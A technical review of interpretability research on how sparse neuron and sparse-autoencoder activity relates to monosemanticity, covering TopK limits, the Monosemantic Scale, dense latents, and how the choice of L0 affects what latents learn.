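Researchers set the feature frequency in toy models, but they have to estimate it in language models. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) uses sparse coding, which describes each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, each scaled by a coefficient. To estimate how many features an input contains, the researchers added the reconstruction error to a penalty on the size of the coefficients, then divided the total by both the average largest coefficient and the strength of the penalty.

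They first tested this estimate on synthetic data with a known number of active features. The estimate was close to the true number up to about 20 but levelled off after that. Counting nonzero coefficients gave numbers that were too high.

They then applied the method to the token embeddings of BERT, TinyStories and GPT models, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the network. All had far fewer active features than random Gaussian data appeared to have. In four small BERT models, activations were sparsest in the first layer, less sparse in the middle and sparser again near the end.

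This is evidence that language models represent each input with relatively few features, but it doesn't show how rare each feature is. If inputs contain ten features on average, the average feature appears in 1 per cent of inputs when there are 1,000 features in total and in 0.1 per cent when there are 10,000. Superposition matters most when features greatly outnumber dimensions, but Deng and colleagues note that the method may work less well in that case because the data start to look Gaussian.

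Sparse autoencoders give a firing frequency for each latent, but we can't check whether the latents match the true features of a real language model because, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) points out, nobody knows what those features are. The latents' frequencies also vary greatly. In the typical autoencoder that Zhang and Wang evaluated, 0.02 to 0.04 per cent of latents were active on more than 90 per cent of inputs, but in one autoencoder, 10 per cent were.

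If the frequencies of real features vary as much, an average is a poor guide to which features share neurons. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a small scale by changing the frequency of one of the five features in a pentagon. When that feature was more common than the others, their directions moved away from it. When it was about 2.5 times rarer, the best solution dropped it and arranged the other four in opposite pairs.

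## Testing whether sparse activity predicts single-concept neurons

Researchers can't directly observe how rare a language model's features are, but they can count how often its neurons fire. If sparse activity reliably indicated that a neuron was monosemantic, this count would be an easy substitute for a content score. One way to test this is to force a network's neurons to be sparsely active and see whether they become easier to interpret.

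### Allowing only eight active neurons

The strongest positive evidence comes from *Sparse Transformer*. Its language models have five layers, each with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Each MLP in the main model has 8,192 neurons and sets all but the eight largest activations to zero, so at most 0.1 per cent of its neurons are active on any token.

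The researchers used automated interpretation to score 100 randomly chosen neurons, with GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and judge. They tested each neuron on 20 new examples, half of which activated it. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per MLP | Limit on active neurons | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | none | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
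| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | none | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | none | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |

All the models had the same number of layers, random seed, training data and number of training steps. At equal width, the sparse and dense models differ only in the limit on active neurons, and the sparse model's margin over guessing is more than twice as large. The sparse model's neurons are also clearer than those of a dense model with equal loss, meaning one that predicts text equally well.

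The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons at several levels of activation and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs or loud noises. Forcing the neuron for hunger to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely as the next word in a story about a hungry boy looking for something to eat.

Limiting how many neurons can be active makes the model slightly worse at predicting text, but a wider MLP can compensate. Across 35 models, the loss was roughly proportional to M^−0.038 × K^−0.015, where M is the MLP's width and K is the number of neurons allowed to be active. According to this formula, if K is reduced from 64 to 8, the MLP must be about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same.

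The scores may still be too favorable to the sparse neurons, which fire on about one token in a thousand on average. The test is balanced, so it doesn't show how many false alarms these neurons' descriptions would produce in ordinary text. The same score would correspond to higher precision for a neuron that fires more often.

The limit also removes weak activations. If a neuron responds strongly to loud noises and weakly to many other things, the weak responses will rarely be among the eight largest. The neuron then looks more monosemantic even if its incoming weights are the same. This helps someone tracing the computation, since the deleted responses no longer affect later layers, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from what the neurons learned. One could check by rescoring the dense model of equal width, counting a neuron as active only when it is among the eight strongest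 on that token.

The limit controls how many neurons fire on each token, but not how often each neuron fires. The same eight neurons could fire on every token while the rest were dead, as in the earlier table with one live unit. Regularly resetting near-silent neurons makes this less likely. In the main model, 3.5 per cent of neurons were dead, compared with 22.9 per cent in a model twice as wide with the same limit. Because the resets affect how activity is spread over neurons, the experiment tests the limit and the resets together.

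It also uses short children's stories, which probably contain far fewer concepts than general text, so a layer of 8,192 neurons may have room to separate most of them. When the researchers trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. Limiting activity might therefore help less in a narrow network or one trained on more varied text.

Finally, the comparison is between networks, so it shows that training with a strict limit can produce clearer neurons, but not that the least active neurons within a network are the clearest.

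### Reducing activity without setting it to zero

Softmax linear units, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, are a gentler way to make neurons less active. They multiply each neuron's input by its softmax weight, which is the exponential of that input divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the inputs. With inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the outputs are about 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. The largest output is about 80 times each of the others, up from 4 times for the inputs.

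But the small activations can still carry information. The next layer can recover the original values of 1 by multiplying the small outputs by 23, if its weights are large enough. A researcher who ignores activations below 0.1 would see one active neuron and miss the other three. As *Sparse Transformer* notes, Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that lower activity could hide polysemantic neurons instead of eliminating them.

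Setting activations to exactly zero prevents later layers from using them, but a neuron can still respond strongly to two unrelated concepts, particularly if the concepts never occur together.

### Comparing sparsity and selectivity in the same networks

In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) measured both sparsity and specialisation in small networks with 1,000 hidden neurons. (Grokking is when a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later.) In one task, the inputs came from four clusters, and Leon scored each neuron's specialisation from the share of its activity in each cluster. The score is 0 if the neuron is equally active in all four and 1 if it is active in only one.

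The table compares two versions of the network, each averaged over 20 training runs. The only difference in set-up is that one used all its incoming connections and the other used 35 per cent.

| Measure | All connections | 35% of connections |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of inputs on which a neuron is silent | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Hoyer index along rows (lifetime) | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| Hoyer index down columns (population) | 0.829 | 0.847 |
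| Specialisation | 0.726 | 0.429 |
| Share of dead neurons | 0 | 0 |

The sparsity measures are almost the same in both versions, but specialisation is much lower in the second. Sparsity is probably similar because both versions regulate how often each neuron fires. A neuron's threshold rises when it fires more often than a target rate and falls when it fires less often, which keeps its firing rate near the target regardless of what it responds to.

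Larger differences in sparsity did go with differences in specialisation. In the version with all connections, turning on all of Leon's regulatory mechanisms raised the share of silent activations on the training data from about 0.20 to 0.82 and specialisation from about 0.11 to 0.72. A researcher who saw only these two networks might conclude that sparsity predicts specialisation well.

Another of Leon's tasks shows how dead neurons can distort such comparisons. The network had to multiply the first three signs in a list of 40. In the version that learned the task fastest, the average neuron was silent on 86.3 per cent of inputs. But 83.3 per cent of the neurons were dead, so the rest must have been silent on only about 18 per cent of inputs.

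*Representation learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules* (Park, 2022), an undergraduate thesis, compared population sparseness with class selectivity in networks trained on handwritten digits. The Hoyer index and CCMAS, the class selectivity index described earlier, usually rose together as Park varied the training method. But with one method, widening the hidden layer increased sparseness and reduced selectivity. The measures also diverged in a network that had barely learned the task, where the Hoyer index was about 0.35 and CCMAS was close to 0.

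Some of the agreement may come from how the two measures are calculated. Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 0.6 for one digit and 0.5 for the others, which gives a CCMAS of 0.09. Subtracting 0.4 from every activation lowers the means to 0.2 and 0.1 and raises CCMAS to 0.33, although the difference between the means is still 0.1. Subtracting a constant also raises the Hoyer index, as long as the activations remain positive. Park acknowledges that CCMAS can be misleading.

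### Specialised neurons that respond to everything

A neuron's weights can suggest a single purpose even if its activity doesn't. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera et al., 2026) measured weights and activity separately in networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons. The data came from 25 clusters. In each cluster, the correct output depended on a different input coordinate, called the cluster's predictive coordinate. The networks received no cluster labels, so to do well they had to recognise an input's cluster and then use the right coordinate.

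The researchers called a neuron specialised if its weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with one cluster's centre, that cluster's predictive coordinate, or a combination of the two. They then squared the neuron's activations, averaged them within each cluster, and divided the average for its own cluster by the sum of the averages for all 25 clusters. They counted the neuron as monosemantic if this share was above one half. A neuron that responded equally to every cluster would have a share of 0.04.

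The tests covered two standard activation functions, ReLU and GELU, and two gated ones, ReGLU and SwiGLU. A gated neuron multiplies two signals, each computed with its own weights.

| Activation function | Specialised neurons, as a share of those in use | Monosemantic neurons, as a share of specialised ones | Average share of activity in own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.7% | 65.7% | 0.654 |
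| GELU | 77.7% | 45.7% | 0.442 |
| ReGLU | 44.3% | 95.6% | 0.945 |
| SwiGLU | 57.7% | 71.8% | 0.665 |

Networks with GELU had the highest share of specialised neurons, but fewer than half of those neurons were monosemantic. (The neurons "in use" are the smallest group that accounts for 99.9 per cent of total importance to the output, so this has nothing to do with how often they fire.)

A specialised neuron can respond to every cluster because of how the researchers generated the data. Each predictive coordinate varied by the same amount in all 25 clusters, even though it affected the correct output in only one. A neuron with all its weights on one cluster's predictive coordinate is perfectly specialised, but it is equally active in every cluster, so its share is 0.04. To be monosemantic, it also has to detect the cluster. A gated neuron can use one signal to detect the cluster and the other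 to read the predictive coordinate, which probably explains the high figure for ReGLU.

One strength of this method is that the weights determine which cluster counts as the neuron's own. A neuron that fires on a few random inputs can have a high CCMAS, but it would usually score low on this test because it would fire on inputs from another cluster. The weakness is that the 25 clusters are synthetic and clearly separated, whereas concepts in real text overlap.

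### Neurons that recur across models

Dravid and colleagues found that some neurons become clearer as models grow. The measure they used is easily mistaken for a measure of sparse activity. They studied Rosetta Neurons, which have similar activations in independently trained models. To find them, they ran two models on the same inputs and matched a neuron in one model with a neuron in the other if each was the other's most highly correlated counterpart.

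In models with up to 30 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta Neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore had about three to five times as many Rosetta Neurons, so they made up a smaller share of the total. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number of matches didn't grow systematically with network size.

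As language models got larger, the average kurtosis of the similarities between a neuron's output weights and the vocabulary tokens rose for Rosetta Neurons and fell towards zero for other neurons. In larger image models, GPT-5.4 also judged a larger share of Rosetta Neurons monosemantic, and a smaller share of other neurons.

We can calculate this kurtosis from the neuron's weights without running the model, so it differs from lifetime and population sparseness, which use activations. A neuron that promotes only the word "dog" would have a high kurtosis even if it fired on every input or never fired at all. Conversely, a neuron that responds only to dogs might have a kurtosis near zero if it affects the output through later layers instead of promoting particular words.

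So the result for language models doesn't show that Rosetta Neurons are sparsely active. They might be, since two neurons that both fire strongly on the same few tokens will have highly correlated activations. Comparing the firing frequencies of matched and unmatched neurons would test this.

Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. As a network grows, the most important features get cleaner neurons, while a growing number of less important ones remain mixed. If a feature's importance is proportional to r^−β, where r is its rank, the number of features with their own recognisable neuron grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. The observed powers of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2.

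The researchers' test on computer code shows how much matched and unmatched neurons can differ. A Rosetta Neuron had an F1 score of 0.98 at picking out JavaScript from a collection of code in several programming languages. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript, but had no match in the other model, scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 of random selection. It also responded to similar languages and to web code in general.

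### A "monosemantic scale" that measures sparseness

In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) argue that large models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. As part of their evidence, they used labelled text to identify neurons for French, and found that turning one off damaged a small model's predictions for French text more than a large model's. This could also happen if large models have several neurons for French, so that losing one matters less.

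To suppress monosemantic neurons during training, Wang and colleagues needed a measure that was fast and required no labels. They defined the Monosemantic Scale as

φ = (z − mean)² / variance

where z is the neuron's activation on the current input, and the mean and variance come from its earlier activations. They reasoned that a monosemantic neuron fires rarely and strongly, so an activation far from the mean is a sign of one. The formula contains nothing about what the inputs have in common.

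The table below applies it to the three units from the earlier 100-input example and to a fourth unit that is silent on only two inputs.

| Unit | Active on | φ when active | φ when silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog unit | Both dog photographs | 49 | 0.02 |
| Mixed unit | One dog photograph and one tax form | 49 | 0.02 |
| Animal unit | All 50 animal photographs | 1 | 1 |
| Nearly always active | 98 inputs | 0.02 | 49 |

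The dog unit and the mixed unit get the same scores, and the animal unit looks much less monosemantic than either. For a binary unit that fires on a fraction p of inputs, φ is (1 − p)/p when it fires, so the score depends only on firing frequency.

For graded activations, φ is closely related to kurtosis. Its average over all inputs is 1 for every neuron, and the average of its square is the neuron's lifetime kurtosis. The dog unit's lifetime kurtosis is 48, which is the excess kurtosis of 45 from the earlier table plus 3. Neurons with extreme values of φ therefore have high lifetime kurtosis, so the Monosemantic Scale measures lifetime sparseness.

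Wang and colleagues suppressed the neuron with the highest φ in each batch while fine-tuning existing networks. The average score of BERT, a language model, on a set of language tasks rose from 79.6 to 80.2. With the same settings, the accuracy of three image classifiers rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. These results suggest that reducing extreme activations may help slightly, but they don't show that monosemantic neurons harm performance.

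Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, tested the scale on the ten neurons in each model that best predicted a labelled feature, such as the programming language of a text. These neurons generally had much higher values of φ on inputs with their feature than on other inputs. This is expected because a neuron can predict a feature only if its activation changes when the feature is present. The test shows that neurons chosen for their selectivity tend to have high values of φ, but researchers who use the scale need the reverse to be true, that neurons with high values of φ tend to be selective.

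A better test is to take the highest values of φ and check which inputs produced them. The same researchers calculated the False Killing Rate, the share of these extreme activations that occurred on inputs without the neuron's preferred feature. They defined the preferred feature as the one with the highest average φ. In a model with 70 million parameters, with the cut-off set at the top 1 per cent, the rate varied widely between three datasets, each with nine labels.

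| Labels | Extreme activations outside the preferred feature |
|---|---|
| Natural languages | 5.2% |
| Sources of text | 21.8% |
| Programming and markup languages | 67% |

If the nine labels were equally common and extreme activations occurred at random, the figure would be around 89 per cent, or somewhat lower because the preferred feature is chosen afterwards. The scale is therefore not very informative for computer code. Wang and colleagues blame the dataset, since few neurons in this small model predicted its labels well. But a measure can't replace a content score if it works only when the concepts are as distinct as French and German.

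They also found that φ distinguished preferred features less clearly in larger models, and concluded that larger models are more polysemantic. Broad labels could produce the same trend, because a neuron in a large model that responds to one narrow concept found in several programming languages would seem to mix those languages. The finding is still compatible with that of Dravid and colleagues. The 1,000 neurons tested at each size were a random sample, so most would have been ordinary neurons, which also became less selective in the Rosetta study.

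In the 2025 study, the researchers then penalised high values of φ while training models from scratch for a tenth of the usual number of steps. Accuracy rose on most of the main tests but fell in five of six comparisons on an easier set of science questions. The researchers suggest that monosemantic neurons work like rote memory, which helps with simple tasks and interferes with difficult ones. But the penalty acts on any extreme activation, so the results could also be a general effect of making activity less sparse.

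*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) recommends the opposite, that training should encourage monosemanticity. It finds no clear relation between monosemanticity and model size, and reports that training a model on human preferences made it more monosemantic. Adding a term that reduced correlations between features improved the results of this training on three datasets.

However, they measure monosemanticity with a proxy based on decorrelation and activation sparsity, which doesn't capture meaning either. Suppose we test two neurons on a dog, a horse, a tax form and a letter. One responds to the dog and the tax form, and the other to the dog and the letter. Their correlation is 0, although each responds to both an animal and a document.

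## Choosing and judging sparsity in sparse autoencoders

Training a sparse autoencoder requires choosing what kind of sparsity to impose and how much. Common training rules limit different quantities, and much of the difference doesn't show up in L0, the figure researchers usually report. Studies disagree about whether a lower L0 makes latents more monosemantic, partly because some scores rise whenever latents fire less often.

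### What each training rule limits

The encoder first computes a provisional activation for every latent on every input. The training rule then determines which activations reach the decoder and how large they are.

Early sparse autoencoders for language models used an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the activations to the training loss, where λ is a constant. This penalises total activation, so one latent at 4 adds the same penalty as four latents at 1. The penalty also makes activations too small. Suppose the correct value of a latent is x, and its direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the other active directions. Training then minimises (x − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's activation, and the minimum is at z = x − λ/2. Every active latent is therefore too small by λ/2, and a latent whose correct value is below λ/2 has an activation of zero.

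TopK autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by keeping the k largest activations on each input and setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so an average of k latents are active per input, but the number can vary between inputs. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) independently proposed nearly the same rule, called Mutual Choice. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each latent, and the strength of a penalty indirectly determines L0.

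Feature Choice, Ayonrinde's other rule, gives each latent a quota of inputs per batch. Makhzani and Frey (2014) had used a similar rule, which they called lifetime sparsity, in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*. It keeps only the largest few per cent of each unit's activations across a batch.

The following example uses the provisional activations of four latents on a batch of four inputs to show how much the choice of rule matters.

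| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Latent B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent C | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each rule below keeps four of the sixteen activations, so the average L0 is always 1.

| Rule | Active latents on inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 | Inputs that activate A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, one latent per input | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
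| BatchTopK, four activations in total | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| Feature Choice, one input per latent | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

TopK controls how many latents are active for each input (the columns of the response table), but not how many inputs activate each latent (the rows). Here it leaves one latent always on and three dead. Feature Choice controls the rows instead, and leaves input 3 with no active latents.

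Equal quotas suit concepts that are equally common. If a latent fires on 1 per cent of inputs but its concept appears in only 0.1 per cent, the concept is absent for at least nine tenths of its firings. Makhzani and Frey trained autoencoders on handwritten digits with quotas of different sizes. With a large quota, units learned tiny local patterns. A smaller quota produced longer pen strokes, which were more useful for classifying digits, but an even smaller one produced patterns too global to break a digit into parts. They removed the quota after training, so the finished network's activations could be less sparse than those the decoder had used during training.

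### What L0 leaves out

An autoencoder with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64 has a mean firing frequency of 64/16,384, or 0.39 per cent, because the average fraction of latents active on an input equals the average fraction of inputs on which a latent fires. The same L0 could arise if every latent fired on 0.39 per cent of inputs, or if 32 latents fired on every input and the other 16,352 shared the remaining 32 places, firing on 0.20 per cent of inputs on average.

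In the second case, half of the latents active on any input are active on every input, so they can't help explain what distinguishes one input from another. The pseudosparseness index described earlier would detect this. If the latents otherwise fire independently, the index is about 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

Real autoencoders seem to fall between these extremes. Ayonrinde ranked latents by firing frequency and found that the frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies do. For autoencoders trained on GPT-2, the frequency of the latent with rank i was roughly proportional to 1/(i + 6.8). On this curve, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, about 76 latents would fire on more than 10 per cent of inputs and account for almost a third of L0, while the median latent would fire on 0.10 per cent. These figures are rough because the curve fits the middle ranks best.

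In Feature Choice, quotas based on this curve also worked better than equal quotas, improving a measure of how much of the language model's performance remains when reconstructions replace its activations by more than 10 per cent. That supports the view that features differ widely in frequency, but it doesn't show that the latents are easier to interpret.

Reports of L0 should therefore include a histogram of firing frequencies. A simple summary is the share of L0 that comes from latents that fire above some frequency, such as 10 per cent. This share is the sum of those latents' firing frequencies divided by L0.

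### Latents that fire on many inputs

Researchers have often suspected that frequently active latents are a by-product of training, and some have added penalties to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, using autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B. They call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

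Researchers removed the directions of an autoencoder's dense latents from the activations of one late layer, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. Dense latents therefore arise from something in the language model's own activations, although this experiment can't show what that something represents.

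Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Counting the two as separate concepts would count one signal twice.

Sun and colleagues identified six kinds of dense latent.

| Kind | What it tracks or does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 |
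| Context-binding | Which of a passage's main ideas is current | Strengthening the latent shifts the model's writing towards that idea |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | For some, removing the direction changes how uncertain the model's predictions are |
| Alphabet | Makes next tokens with a certain first letter more or less likely | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share the letter |
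| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word type predicts firing with an AUC of about 0.8 for many latents (0.5 is chance) |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

The principal-component latents have a known direction but no known meaning, and some nullspace latents had almost no effect on uncertainty. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents, even counting all six kinds. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

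The alphabet latents show that how often a latent fires can be a poor guide to how clear its function is. One latent fires on 16 per cent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Another fires on only 0.6 per cent of tokens and affects words beginning with "br", and 91 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with B. These counts measure the latents' effects on the output, so they don't show whether the inputs that activate the latents have anything in common.

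Context-binding latents are harder to classify. A pair of these latents seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent of a pair at a time, let the model continue the text, and used a second model to judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 most successful pairs, the judgement was unclear in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other passages. Such a latent has a fairly clear meaning within a passage but no fixed meaning across passages. Automated interpretation, which collects examples from many passages, would probably rate it as polysemantic.

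### Setting L0 too low

*Sparse but Wrong* argues that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features actually present, and that setting it too high or too low changes what the latents learn. Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice between shorter explanations at lower values and better reconstruction at higher ones.

To test this, the researchers generated activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 present on each input. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 5, 11 or 18. At 11, each latent's direction matched a single feature. At 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. At 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for common features were affected most.

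An example shows why a low limit encourages mixing. Suppose feature B appears in 40 per cent of inputs, with a value of 1 when present, and the constant that the decoder adds to every reconstruction includes 0.4 of B. Suppose also that whenever feature A's latent fires, the limit prevents B's latent from firing.

| Share of inputs with A that also contain B | Best amount of B to add to A's direction | Error for B without mixing | Error for B with mixing |
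|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10% | −0.3 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Here the error is the mean squared error over inputs that contain A. Training adds some of B to A's latent if A and B tend to occur together, and subtracts some if they tend to occur separately. A's direction stays free of B only if B is equally common with and without A.

The same pattern appeared in the toy experiments, even when L0 was only slightly too low. With five features and a true L0 of 2, the researchers started an autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from the correct directions, adding or subtracting other features according to their correlations.

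This undermines a standard practice of preferring the autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error at a given L0. In the experiment with 50 features, the trained autoencoder with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. An autoencoder built from the correct features and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88, so anyone following this practice would choose the trained one.

Starting L0 too high is also safer than starting it too low. When L0 began at 20 and fell to 11 during training, the latents still learned the correct features. When it began at 2 and rose to 11, many latents remained wrong.

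These results describe the latents' decoder directions, not the inputs that activate them. A latent could fire on exactly the right inputs and still have a contaminated direction. Someone who only reads its top-activating examples might not notice the contamination, but adding that direction to a language model's activations would change several features at once.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the researchers looked for an indirect sign of it. Latents that mix the same features have more similar decoder directions, and in the toy model the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of these directions was lowest at the true L0. The researchers then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both, the similarity rose steeply when L0 fell below about 200. An L0 of about 200 also gave the best results on a benchmark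 of more than 100 classification tasks, where a simple classifier could use only a few latents. Many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

The evidence from language models is weaker than that from toy models. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of L0 above 200, so this test is better at ruling out low values than at finding the best one. Good classification from a few latents also doesn't require each latent to be monosemantic. And a single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 in another Gemma layer, some latents seemed to become purer and others more mixed.

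### Precision and recall against known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. A few features are common and most are rare. Many are correlated, and some can occur only when a broader one is present, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". Inputs contain 34 features on average. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, because autoencoders trained on language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

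The researchers matched each latent to the known feature with the most similar direction and treated each firing as a prediction that the feature was present. As they raised L0 from 15 to 45, recall rose and precision fell.

Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested groups of latents to each reconstruct the input on their own, had the highest average F1, about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974. The comparison favours the classifiers because they had the labels and a threshold tuned for each feature, and because the researchers tested them only on the 4,096 most common features. But it shows that the activations contained the information and that the autoencoders failed to isolate it.

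Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 of 25 suited most of the autoencoders, although the true L0 was 34. A likely reason is that 4,096 latents can't cover all the features, so fewer than 34 latents should be active. If so, the best L0 depends on the number of latents as well as the data.

Reconstruction quality was again a poor guide to F1 score. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones missed, reconstructed the activations best but had low F1 scores. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed the activations relatively poorly.

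Many monosemanticity scores are calculated only from the inputs on which a latent fires, so they measure its precision but not its recall. We should therefore expect these scores to be higher when L0 is low, even if the latents detect their features less reliably.

### Whether sparser autoencoders separate concepts better

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* compares autoencoders with a content score based on labelled text. For each unit, the researchers estimate how its activations are distributed within each of k concepts. They then compute

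D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the k distributions mixed together minus their average entropy. D is 0 if the unit's activations have the same distribution for every concept, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The final score is the average over units.

The table gives the scores for Gemma-2-2B's own neurons and for four autoencoders.

| Labels | Neurons | 16,000 latents, L0 116 | 16,000 latents, L0 285 | 65,000 latents, L0 93 | 65,000 latents, L0 197 |
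|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.425 | 0.600 | 0.549 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.567 | 0.709 | 0.626 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.389 | 0.446 | 0.407 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.543 | 0.680 | 0.644 |
| Types of name | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.511 | 0.621 | 0.537 |

All the autoencoders separated the concepts better than the neurons did. At equal width, the autoencoder with the lower L0 scored higher in all ten comparisons, and the researchers conclude that sparsity plays a critical role.

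However, part of this result may be due to a special rule the researchers use, which gives a unit a score of 1 if all its activations belong to one concept. A latent that fires on a single random text gets a perfect score. With four equally common news topics, one that fires on two random texts has a 25 per cent chance of a perfect score, and one that fires on three has a 6 per cent chance. Without this rule, the formula gives a D of only 0.05 to a latent that fires on 1 per cent of the texts about one topic and on no others, if we count its silent inputs as zeros. Lowering L0 probably produces more latents that fire only a few times, which would raise the average score even if the latents were no more meaningful.

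In the paper's own intervention tests, neither the sparser nor the less sparse autoencoders were clearly better overall. The researchers tried to remove one concept from the model without harming the others, using a new method that weakens each activation according to how likely it is to come from the target concept. They measured success as the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. By this measure, the less sparse autoencoder (the one with the higher L0) did better in seven of the ten comparisons, but it also damaged general text prediction more in eight of them.

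Across all models and datasets, the separation score correlated at 0.77 with the average success of this and three similar methods. But that calculation includes the original neurons, which generally did worse on both measures, so the correlation doesn't show that a lower L0 makes interventions more precise.

### Adding a penalty to TopK autoencoders

TopK fixes how many latents are active on each input but doesn't determine how activity is distributed among them. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) adds two kinds of penalty and tests each separately. Both act on the activations before TopK selection.

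One method penalises the activations that TopK discards. It pushes a latent towards zero on inputs where that latent isn't among the k strongest, and leaves the surviving activations almost unchanged.

The other penalises the sum of the activations divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. The square of this quantity is n times the Treves-Rolls ratio, where n is the number of latents included. Reducing it is therefore the same as increasing population sparseness, which concentrates activity in the few strongest latents.

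The researchers trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on the outputs of three image networks. They applied the penalties only to latents that TopK had selected at least once in the batch, because penalising the others produced many more dead latents. They measured the results with the MonoSemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a latent are similar, and with class purity, the share of a latent's firings that come from its most common class. The table gives the averages for a vision transformer on ImageNet, where the penalties helped most.

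| k | MonoSemanticity, no penalty | Penalty on discarded activations | Ratio penalty | Purity, no penalty | Penalty on discarded activations | Ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 | 0.244 | 0.384 | 0.310 |
| 64 | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 | 0.127 | 0.174 | 0.156 |
| 128 | 0.155 | 0.193 | 0.164 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 0.066 |

Reconstruction with a penalty was about as good as without one, or slightly better. The gains in MonoSemanticity score were much smaller for SigLIP2, another of the networks, where penalizing discarded activations raised the score from 0.586 to 0.594 at k = 32.

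The MonoSemanticity score improved partly because of how the method was set up. Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty to maximise this score on validation data, and they measured image similarity with the same network whose outputs they decomposed. Class purity is a more independent check because it uses labels, and it also rose in nearly every case.

Purity would fall as k rises even if every latent detected one broad concept perfectly, so the decline is not evidence that a higher k makes latents polysemantic. At k = 32, a latent with the average firing frequency fires on about 195 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Each class has only 50 images, so the latent's purity can't exceed 0.26. This limit falls to 0.13 at k = 64 and 0.06 at k = 128, almost exactly the averages in the table without a penalty. An average can exceed the limit because latents that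 fire less often can have higher purity.

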